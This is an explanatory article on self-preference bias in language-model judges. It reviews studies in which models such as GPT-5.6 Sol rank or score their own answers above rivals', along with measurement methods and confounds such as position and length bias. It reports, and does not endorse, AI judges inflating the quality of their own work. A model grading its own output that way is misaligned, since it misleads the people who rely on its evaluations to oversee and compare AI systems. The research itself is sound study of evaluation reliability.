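# Self-preference bias when language models judge their own and rival models' outputs

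## What self-preference means and how language models are used as judges

A large language model is a program that learns how to continue a text by training on many examples. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used language models to grade this kind of work. They give a model a question and one or more answers, usually written by other models, and ask which answer is better or how good an answer is. The model that grades is called the judge, and the model that wrote an answer is called that answer's generator.

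A model used as a judge often has to score its own output or compare it with a rival's. Many judges score their own output higher than other judges do. Newer models still do this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions. On average, each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did.

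### Why models grade models

Human graders are slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid people $20 to judge 20 questions, or $1 per question. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges, the most expensive of which cost $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. A token is a word or part of a word. At that price, a 2,000-token prompt cost one cent.

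Harder tasks take more time and money to grade. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built on real professional tasks, experts needed over an hour for each comparison. In *PaperBench* (2025), where models try to replicate published AI research, even a model judge, though far cheaper than an expert, cost about $66 per submission because it checked each item of a long rubric separately.

Language models are inexpensive judges, and their verdicts often match people's. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 open-ended questions in a test called MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

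A raw percentage flatters a judge somewhat, since two graders who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges reached 79% to 85% raw agreement with the human votes but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which is their explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it, since 85% agreement with two equally likely verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain the rest, because the percentage leaves out pairs that the human called a tie and the kappa apparently counts them. Zheng and colleagues' figure for GPT-4 with ties included was 66%, which converts to a kappa of about 0.49. Their human voters agreed with each other only 63%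 of the time on that count, so a kappa near 0.5 is roughly the level of agreement between humans.

How far one can trust a judge depends a good deal on the task. On objective criteria, such as whether a computed value is right, the model grader in *MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, agreed with human experts 96.2% of the time, against 99.8% between the experts. GDPval's experimental grader, which compared whole pieces of work, managed 66% against 71%. Marks on an absolute scale can go badly wrong even when the order is tolerable. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked 56 student projects 41 points out of 100 lower, on average, than the teaching assistants had, and GPT-6 Sol marked them 48 points lower. Their totals still correlated with the assistants' at 0.74 and 0.61. (The models marked without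 a report on whether the students' code ran, and with a slightly different rubric, so some of the severity may come from that.)

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In one case from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One model's answer lists an increase in the money supply three times, while another's lists interest rates, inflation and employment.

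In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In one example, GPT-4 picked the second answer and explained that the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples. The format works well when the answers are similar in quality, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 20 make 190.

In **direct scoring**, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Zheng and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10. This method needs only one request per answer, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when a different model is the judge.

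In **rubric grading**, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion in a list, such as "gives three examples". Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used some criteria that a program can also check, such as "no commas". Other criteria need judgement, such as those on tone and on when to send a patient to hospital in HealthBench, a test for medical chat assistants. Some HealthBench criteria describe things a good answer should leave out. Rubric grading can take many requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions and sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria.

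Some studies mix the formats. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the judges saw all eight answers at once, scored each on five criteria and then ranked them. A ranking without ties also shows which answer the judge preferred in every pair.

### Position and length

A judge can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it, and careless researchers will mistake this for self-preference.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early Claude model, Claude-v1, in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in three cases out of four. The test was hard, since people couldn't always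 tell the answers apart either. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time.

Recent judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, and got 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A judge's figure on one task does not predict its figure on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest 0.041 in their runs. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries, the same model gave conflicting verdicts when the order was swapped on 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the summary shown second both times.

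The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues use a strict rule that counts a win only if the same answer wins both times and treats everything else as a tie. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser rule. If one order produces a winner and the other a tie, the winner stands, and only contradictory verdicts become a tie. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) averages the judge's confidence over the two orders. The choice of rule matters a lot with weak judges. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of Panickssery and colleagues' comparisons, so the strict rule would have left few comparisons with a winner.

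If a researcher had always put the judge's own answer first, without swapping the order, Claude-v1 would have appeared to have a strong self-preference because it tended to favor the first answer regardless of who wrote it. Swapping the order does not remove actual self-preference, because the judge can still favor its own answer when it comes second.

Direct scoring and rubric grading present one answer at a time, so there is no answer order to swap, which Pombal and colleagues count in favour of rubrics. Order within the prompt can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines position bias from the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores and, when a judge scores several criteria at once, from the order of the criteria.

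Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

It is unclear whether current judges still prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 of their judges, but warn that they tried only one prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used deliberately padded answers, reports a clear preference for length in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), almost none in GPT-4o (−0.04) and a slight preference for the shorter answer in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). All four models were also among Norman and colleagues'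 21. The padded pairs look like the better test, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer is often the better one. Even a fair judge should therefore show some correlation with length in ordinary pairs, so a figure near zero for every judge is a little suspicious.

A model that writes long answers and also favors them as a judge will often choose its own, which can look like self-preference even though it would choose anyone else's long answer just as readily.

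### When choosing oneself is a bias

A language model used as a judge shows self-preference when it chooses its own outputs over others' or scores them higher. "Self" means only that the same underlying model wrote the text and judged it. Panickssery and colleagues state that they don't claim the model has any notion of itself.

The rate at which a model chooses its own answers doesn't by itself show whether it is a biased judge. Suppose a model wrote the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. A perfect judge would choose that model's answer 80 times, and so should the model when it is the judge. But the model could also reach 80 by choosing itself in 70 of the 80 comparisons where its answer was better and in 10 of the 20 where it was worse.

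Self-preference bias is the part of self-preference that the quality of the outputs does not justify. To detect it, researchers need a reference verdict, which is a judgment of quality from a source other than the judge. This can be a test result, a human rating or a vote of other models. Self-preference is harmful when the judge chooses its own answer but the reference verdict favours the other one. Chen and colleagues found that, on questions with checkable answers, strong models chose their own answers mostly because those answers were right.

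Leniency can also be mistaken for self-preference. A judge that passes 30% of every model's failed answers, including its own, is lenient but does not favour itself. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare how often a judge passes its own failed answers with how often it passes those of unrelated models. If it passed 30% of its own but only 20% of theirs, it would be showing self-preference.

Some authors use "self-preference" to mean the bias, and others use it for the rate at which a judge chooses its own answers, so two papers' headline numbers may not be comparable. Ansari and colleagues report both a bias measure and a win rate for the judge's own answers, and they warn that the win rate depends on both the quality of the answers and the judge's behaviour.

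### Own text, family text and labelled text

Most studies of self-preference do not tell the judge who wrote each answer. The judge compares its own answer with one from another source, so any preference for its own must come from the text, such as its wording, its layout, the points it covers, or perhaps a mistake the judge would also make. The judge can favour its own answer without recognising it.

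A judge may also show family preference, which means favouring models from the same developer or model line, as when Google's Gemma 3 27B marks Gemma 3 12B. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026) the judges never score their own outputs, so the study can detect family preference but not self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measure the two separately, and they leave a judge's relatives out of the comparison group when measuring its self-preference. Otherwise a judge that overrated its whole family would look fairer than it was. Related models can also include those that learned from the judge's outputs or merely write like it.

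A judge may also favour a text because a label in the prompt attributes it to that judge or its developer, whether or not the label is true. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examines this effect.

These forms of self-preference need different remedies. Removing model names from the prompt addresses bias from labels, but the judge's own text remains as familiar to it as before. Using a different model from the same company as the judge prevents a model from grading its own output, but the judge may still favor output from its own model family.

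### The first reports

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues called the effect self-enhancement bias, a term they took from research on how people judge themselves. For each judge, they calculated how often each of six models beat the others on the MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, and compared these win rates with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

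The human votes partly solve the 80-in-100 problem, since people would also notice if GPT-4's answers really were better, but they don't rule out other explanations. The judges favoured some models besides themselves. Claude-v1 had also preferred padded lists nine times out of ten, so if its own answers were long, some of its 25% could be length bias.

Zheng and colleagues wrote that, because they had little data and the differences were small, "our study cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because one can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later papers have tended to omit the caveat. Both Chen and colleagues and *Who Judges Matters* cite the study as evidence of the bias.

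Other early results also conflicted. In 2023, Koo and colleagues found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 when the models judged answers to questions. A year later, Panickssery and colleagues found the reverse with summaries of news articles, and concluded that researchers needed more datasets before they could generalise.

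## Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people and other judges

Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no single correct answer. Several treatments may suit the same patient, and there are many good ways to word a letter of complaint. For these questions, the reference verdict has to come from people or other language models.

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practising US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors. The questions come from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which physicians compared medical AI tools. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, seeing them in random order and without the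 models' names, for a total of 4,960 rankings.

Every answer therefore has one rank from the model that wrote it and seven from outside judges. The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the difference between the two:

D_jq = [1 / (J − 1)] × Σ_(k≠j) r_kqj − r_jqj

Here J is the number of judges, r_kqj is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer to question q, and 1 is the best rank. The first term is the average rank from the other judges, and the second is the rank the model gives its own answer. If the other judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 4.5 − 3 = +1.5 positions. A weak model can show the bias as easily as a strong one. If the other judges all rank a weak model's answer eighth and the model ranks it sixth, the bias is +2, even though the model ranked five answers above its own.

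On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges had a positive bias, but its size varied widely. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
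| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
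| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The two OpenAI models account for more than half of the pooled figure, and the other six average about 0.77. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges ranked them slightly below the middle of the field.

The measures in the last two columns could have been misleading about self-preference. The own-answer win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge ranked its own answer higher. Claude Opus 5 has the highest rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers best by a wide margin. Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison as Answer Rank Bias but uses marks instead of ranks, so it depends on how each judge uses the scale. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers marks 0.75 points lower than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their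 competitors. Terra presumably marks every model's answers harshly. This doesn't affect ranks, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

Using ranks slightly inflates the measured bias. A judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, so each judge's self-preference worsens the outside ranks of the other answers. If every judge promoted its own answer by b positions, the measured bias would be b + b/7, so the pooled 1.22 corresponds to a promotion of about 1.07 positions.

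The bias score also has a ceiling. The outside judges ranked Opus 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have exceeded about 1.0, and it was 0.97. Ansari and colleagues note that the biases do not track the quality of the answers, and infer that self-preference is a property of the individual judge. That seems right for Sol and Terra, but Opus's middling figure is little evidence of how it would rank its own answers if they were worse.

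### Checks on the medical result

The marking criteria could have caused the judges' preference for their own answers. The criteria were accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and a model might write answers that suit its own interpretation of them. Ansari and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking on 100 of the questions without any criteria. The pooled bias was +1.26, practically the same as before. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose bias of +0.16 had a confidence interval that included zero.

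The judges also showed this bias without being told which model wrote each answer. When the researchers named the models for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15.

Medical specialty made little difference to the bias, which ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine. A shuffling test suggested that chance could produce differences of that size.

Length had a large effect on the rankings but doesn't explain the bias. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. However, all eight judges ranked the same answers, so any shared preference for long answers cancels out when their rankings are compared. Length could explain the bias only if judges differed in how much they preferred long answers and each wrote answers of the length it preferred. On the physicians' questions, judges showed less self-preference when their own answers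 were longer than usual for them, which counts against this explanation.

Ansari and colleagues also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 scenarios from published teaching cases, with a small Mistral model as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The pooled bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 at every length, about half the bias for single answers, with no clear trend. The researchers don't explain why it is smaller.

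The conversations show why Answer Rank Bias is useful. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of the eight after two turns and last after eight turns, which lowered its own-answer win rate from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its Answer Rank Bias fell from +0.62 to +0.41, but a researcher who looked only at win rates would have thought that a strong bias had vanished.

Each model answered each question only once and each judge ranked the answers once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change on a second run.

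### A panel of outside models as the reference

Ansari and colleagues needed eight models that could all rank one another. A researcher studying two models at a time can instead bring in a third party. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the previous section's Chen, Wei and colleagues) used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference verdict. The models under test came mainly from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 lines, so the panel was not judging models closely related to its members.

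Their measure, the DBG score, is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that the panel awards to it. In one pair, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered the same requests from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Qwen awarded itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, and the panel awarded Qwen 54.5%. Measured against the panel, Qwen underrated itself by about two points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Comparing only the two models' verdicts could have suggested that Qwen was favouring itself.

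Small models had much higher scores than large ones. When the opponent was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored +41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored +2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as judges.

The large scores may reflect incompetence more than self-preference. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that has not been trained as an assistant, judged its own answers against those of the trained version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The panel gave the base model about 18% of the wins, and the base model gave itself about 44%, for a score of +25.6. A judge that chose at random would have given itself 50% and scored +32. A model that writes bad answers and can't tell good answers from bad ones will have a high DBG score whether or not it favours itself.

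The score also depends on the opponent, for a reason that is visible in the paper's own mathematics. Let δ be the gap in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The judge then prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, while an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of

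σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same b produces a higher score when the two answers are close in quality. With b = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 2 points if the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored +0.2 against its own raw version, which it beat more than four times out of five, and +6.1 against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much closer match. The +0.2 therefore does not show that Llama is free of self-preference bias.

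Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the panel by asking people to compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The people preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the panel did so 66% of the time. The people and the panel agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, and two graders with those preferences would agree on 54% by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.43, in the same range as the agreement between judges and people on MT-Bench. That is good enough to detect a bias of 20 points, but I would put little weight on scores of two or three points, which are also about the size of the sampling error with the 500 requests they used.

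The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. The rule that bigger judges are fairer has not held up well. In Ansari and colleagues' data, the more capable model of the pair had the larger bias in three of the four families, all but Google's.

### A regression with human scores

With people as the reference, a judge that is simply more lenient than the human graders will seem to favour its own answers.

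Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle this with a regression, a statistical method that splits a score into parts. Leaving out some constants, their model is

judge's score = δ_j + β_j × (human score) + γ_j × (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ_F × (1 if it is a relative's) + error

The term δ_j is the leniency of judge j, and β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-bias γ_j is what remains in the judge's scores for its own answers, and λ_F is its bias towards other models of its family. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and there is no extra leniency, an answer that people score at 0.5 would get 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

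Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models each answer 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, conciseness and faithfulness to the source, and so did the nine models.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost no self-bias, and the two Mistral models had little. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mostly on faithfulness, where the human annotators saw hardly any difference between the models. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

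The biases were small, around 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could change which one ranked higher.

The weak point is the human scores, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in them can inflate the estimates. Suppose that GPT-4o's answers are better in some way that the annotators mostly miss but that GPT-4o notices as a judge. The regression would then count the extra marks as self-bias. The annotators did miss things, or at least disagreed, since Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, averaged only 0.28. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but matching scores are likely even by chance when nearly every answer gets a high mark. The results are also a bit suspicious because two of the strongest models had a positive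 bias and one of the weakest had a negative one.

There are also reasons to think the bias is real. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it too, although it was no longer a strong model. The main findings survived when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from an uninvolved model family, and when they controlled for answer length. Dropping the weakest models made the biases slightly smaller, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant at the paper's fairly lenient 10% level.

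*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports a similar analysis of newer models, with a different result. Ten judges rated selections that models had made, and at first several seemed to favour their own. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. Two more judges gave inflated ratings and hardly distinguished good work from bad. After the researchers allowed for these differences in quality and rating habits, no significant self-preference remained on any criterion, although judges varied a good deal. The result may differ from Ansari and colleagues' because a selection probably carries less of a model's own style than a page of medical advice does.

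### Preference for relatives

Researchers can just as easily make the mistake of comparing a judge's marks for itself with its marks for others when they study whole model families. *Who Judges Matters* measures the size of this mistake. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from all four, and the researchers calculated how much support each judge gave each family. By this comparison, the Qwen judge looks biased because it supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than the others, while the Yi judge looks fair because it supported Yi's about as much as the rest.

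But across the panel, Qwen's answers got the most support and Yi's the least. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias, 7.6 points. Gemma's was 8.4 points and Llama's 3.4. The naive measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers.

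Two human annotators in the same study, who did not know which models had written the answers, agreed on a verdict for 248 of the pairs that all four judges had compared. Adding those verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. The effect should have shrunk if the judges had favoured models from their own family because those models' answers were better. The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs they saw, so they may have missed subtler differences in quality.

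Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to the top than judges from other families did. They say this can't separate family preference from self-preference, because each family's average includes the judge that wrote the answer. I think the figures allow a rough separation. Each family has two judges, which I assume count equally in the average. If the judge that didn't write the answer had no preference for it, averaging the two would cut the bias roughly in half, to about 0.6. To reach 1.27, that judge must have ranked the answer about 1.15 positions higher than judges from other families did, compared with about 1.4 for the judge that wrote it. On those figures, two judges from the same family, such as Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, would favour each other's answers nearly as much as their own, at least on average across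 the four families.

### Judges of image captions

The same approach works for models that grade image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had each of twelve models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

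Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with a column for each judge and a row for each caption writer. They rescaled every column to the same mean and spread to make lenient and harsh judges comparable, then rescaled every row in the same way to make good and bad caption writers comparable. The entry for a model judging its own captions is its philautia score, from the Greek for self-love. It shows how many standard deviations the model's score for its own captions is above the average score those captions got.

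All twelve models had positive scores, with and without the human captions. With the captions, scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, and GPT-4o scored 0.55.

Every model had a positive philautia score, which is good evidence of a general tendency. The order of the models is much less reliable, because the last step divides by how much the judges disagreed about a writer's captions. If eleven judges agree closely, a small excess from the twelfth produces a very large score, and one judge with unusual scores can hide a real bias. That seems to have happened to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose captions got exceptionally low scores from LLaVA-1.5, an older model. When Koyama and colleagues removed LLaVA-1.5 from the table, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. Removing the human captions also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 2.64 to 1.84 and raised GPT-4o's from 0.55 to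 1.08.

Related models also tended to favour one another. Four of the models contain a Qwen language model, though different organisations built them, and 9 of the 12 scores that they gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, one of which reuses a component and training data from it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they come from rival companies. Koyama and colleagues suspect that the two models' training data overlaps but can't check, because the companies don't publish it.

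### Favouritism or shared taste

The main strength of the fixed-answer design is that all the judges rank the same answer, so differences in its quality can't cause a gap between their rankings. But a gap can still have more than one cause.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol was trained to prefer medical answers that open with a firm recommendation and give exact doses. It would write its own answers that way, and they would fit this preference best. As a judge, it would therefore rank them first, and its Answer Rank Bias would be large. But it would rank another model's answer just as high if that answer had the same features. I would call this a taste shared by writer and judge, which is different from favouring an answer because it is one's own.

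Several of the findings fit shared taste better. Siblings favour each other's answers nearly as much as their own. Telling the judges who wrote what did not strengthen the effect. And when Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the DBG score of the raw Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so much of its preference seems to have attached to the wording. (Familiar wording also accounts for part of the effect in *Who Judges Matters*.)

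Sometimes the writer and the judge share an error instead. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the judges marked the caption down, but Gemini gave it full marks. This needn't be favouritism, because a model that misreads a picture when writing a caption will probably misread it again when grading.

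A shared taste can also be correct. Suppose a treatment guideline changed last year and only Sol's training data covers the change. Sol gives the new advice and ranks its own answer first, while the other seven judges follow the old guideline and rank Sol's answer fifth. Sol's bias on that question would be +4, even though it would be the only judge to get the answer right. I doubt this happens often enough to explain an average of +2.94, but Ansari and colleagues' data can't rule it out. They acknowledge that a judge may sometimes prefer its own answer because that answer is clinically better, and their physician review is not yet complete. In the earlier study that supplied the questions, language-model judges differed systematically from physicians, although the two groups generally agreed on which AI tool was best.

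A large panel of outside judges helps less than one might hope, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. When they erred, though, they often erred together, and all three did so 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

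n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. So three frontier models from three companies provided little more independent evidence than one.

Using judges from different companies did not help much in that study. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Earlier work partly contradicts this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. It also found more shared errors among accurate models, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), so the problem may get worse as models improve.

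Shared errors can distort a self-preference measurement in either direction. If the outside judges all undervalue a good answer, the model that wrote it looks biased when it ranks the answer correctly. If all the judges, including the model that wrote the answer, overvalue confident prose, they all rank a confidently written answer too high, and that model's Answer Rank Bias stays at zero.

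## Tests on tasks with a checkable right answer

People and panels of models can both be wrong about which answer is better, but for some tasks a researcher can check without relying on either. A maths problem has one correct result, a multiple-choice question has one correct letter, and a computer program passes its tests or fails them. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one on these tasks has made a mistake, even if its own answer is better written.

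The main study of this kind is *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by Chen and colleagues. They expect their results to carry over to open-ended work, partly because it often contains checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay.

### Eleven judges and seven opponents

Chen and colleagues tested eleven judges, all 2024 models: five from the Qwen2.5 line, four from Llama 3 and two from Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given each judge different opponents, so one judge could seem to favour itself more than another did simply because its opponents were weaker.

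The questions came from three standard benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects (the researchers drew 1,000 questions from it), and MBPP+ has short Python programming tasks with tests to check the code. The judge saw two answers without the models' names and replied with one letter, for the first answer, the second or a tie. It had to answer without first reasoning in writing, which a later section covers as one of the remedies. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers.

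The problems that reveal most are those on which one of the two models was right and the other wrong. Let n_R be the number of problems that only the judge got right, and n_W the number that only the opponent got right. Let s_R and s_W be how often the judge chose its own answer in each group, and s how often it did so on all N problems. The three measures are then

self-preference ratio = s / N

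legitimate self-preference ratio = s_R / (s_R + s_W)

harmful self-preference propensity = s_W / n_W

Chen and colleagues calculate each measure separately for each opponent and then take the plain average over the seven.

Suppose that, out of 500 problems, only the judge is right on 100 and only the opponent is right on 20. The judge chooses itself on 90 of the 100, on 14 of the 20, and on 76 of the other 380, where both models are right or both are wrong. Its self-preference ratio is 180/500, or 36%. Its legitimate share is 90/104, or 87%, so most of its choices of itself are correct when only one model is right. Its harmful propensity is 14/20, or 70%, so it usually chooses itself even when only the opponent is right. A paper could emphasize either of these last two results for the same judge.

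### Better solvers judged better

Models that scored higher on a test were also more accurate judges of answers to it, meaning they more often picked the right answer when only one of the two was right. The correlation between score and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Strong models also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82, and a larger share of those choices was right.

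| Judge | Legitimate share: MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | Harmful propensity: MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 84% | 85% | 86% | 73% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 89% | 81% | 34% | 73% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81% | 69% | 87% | 64% | 47% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 69% | 77% | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 61% | 49% | 30% | 48% | 65% |

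Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly have good reason to prefer their own answers. The figures support this, but some of the pattern would appear even if the models had no ability to judge. A strong model facing weak opponents might have the right answer in 95% of the cases where only one answer is right. If it always chose its own answer without reading either one, its judge accuracy and its legitimate share would both be 95%. A weak model with the same habit might get 30% on both. Across many such judges, the models that solved more tasks would also appear to judge better.

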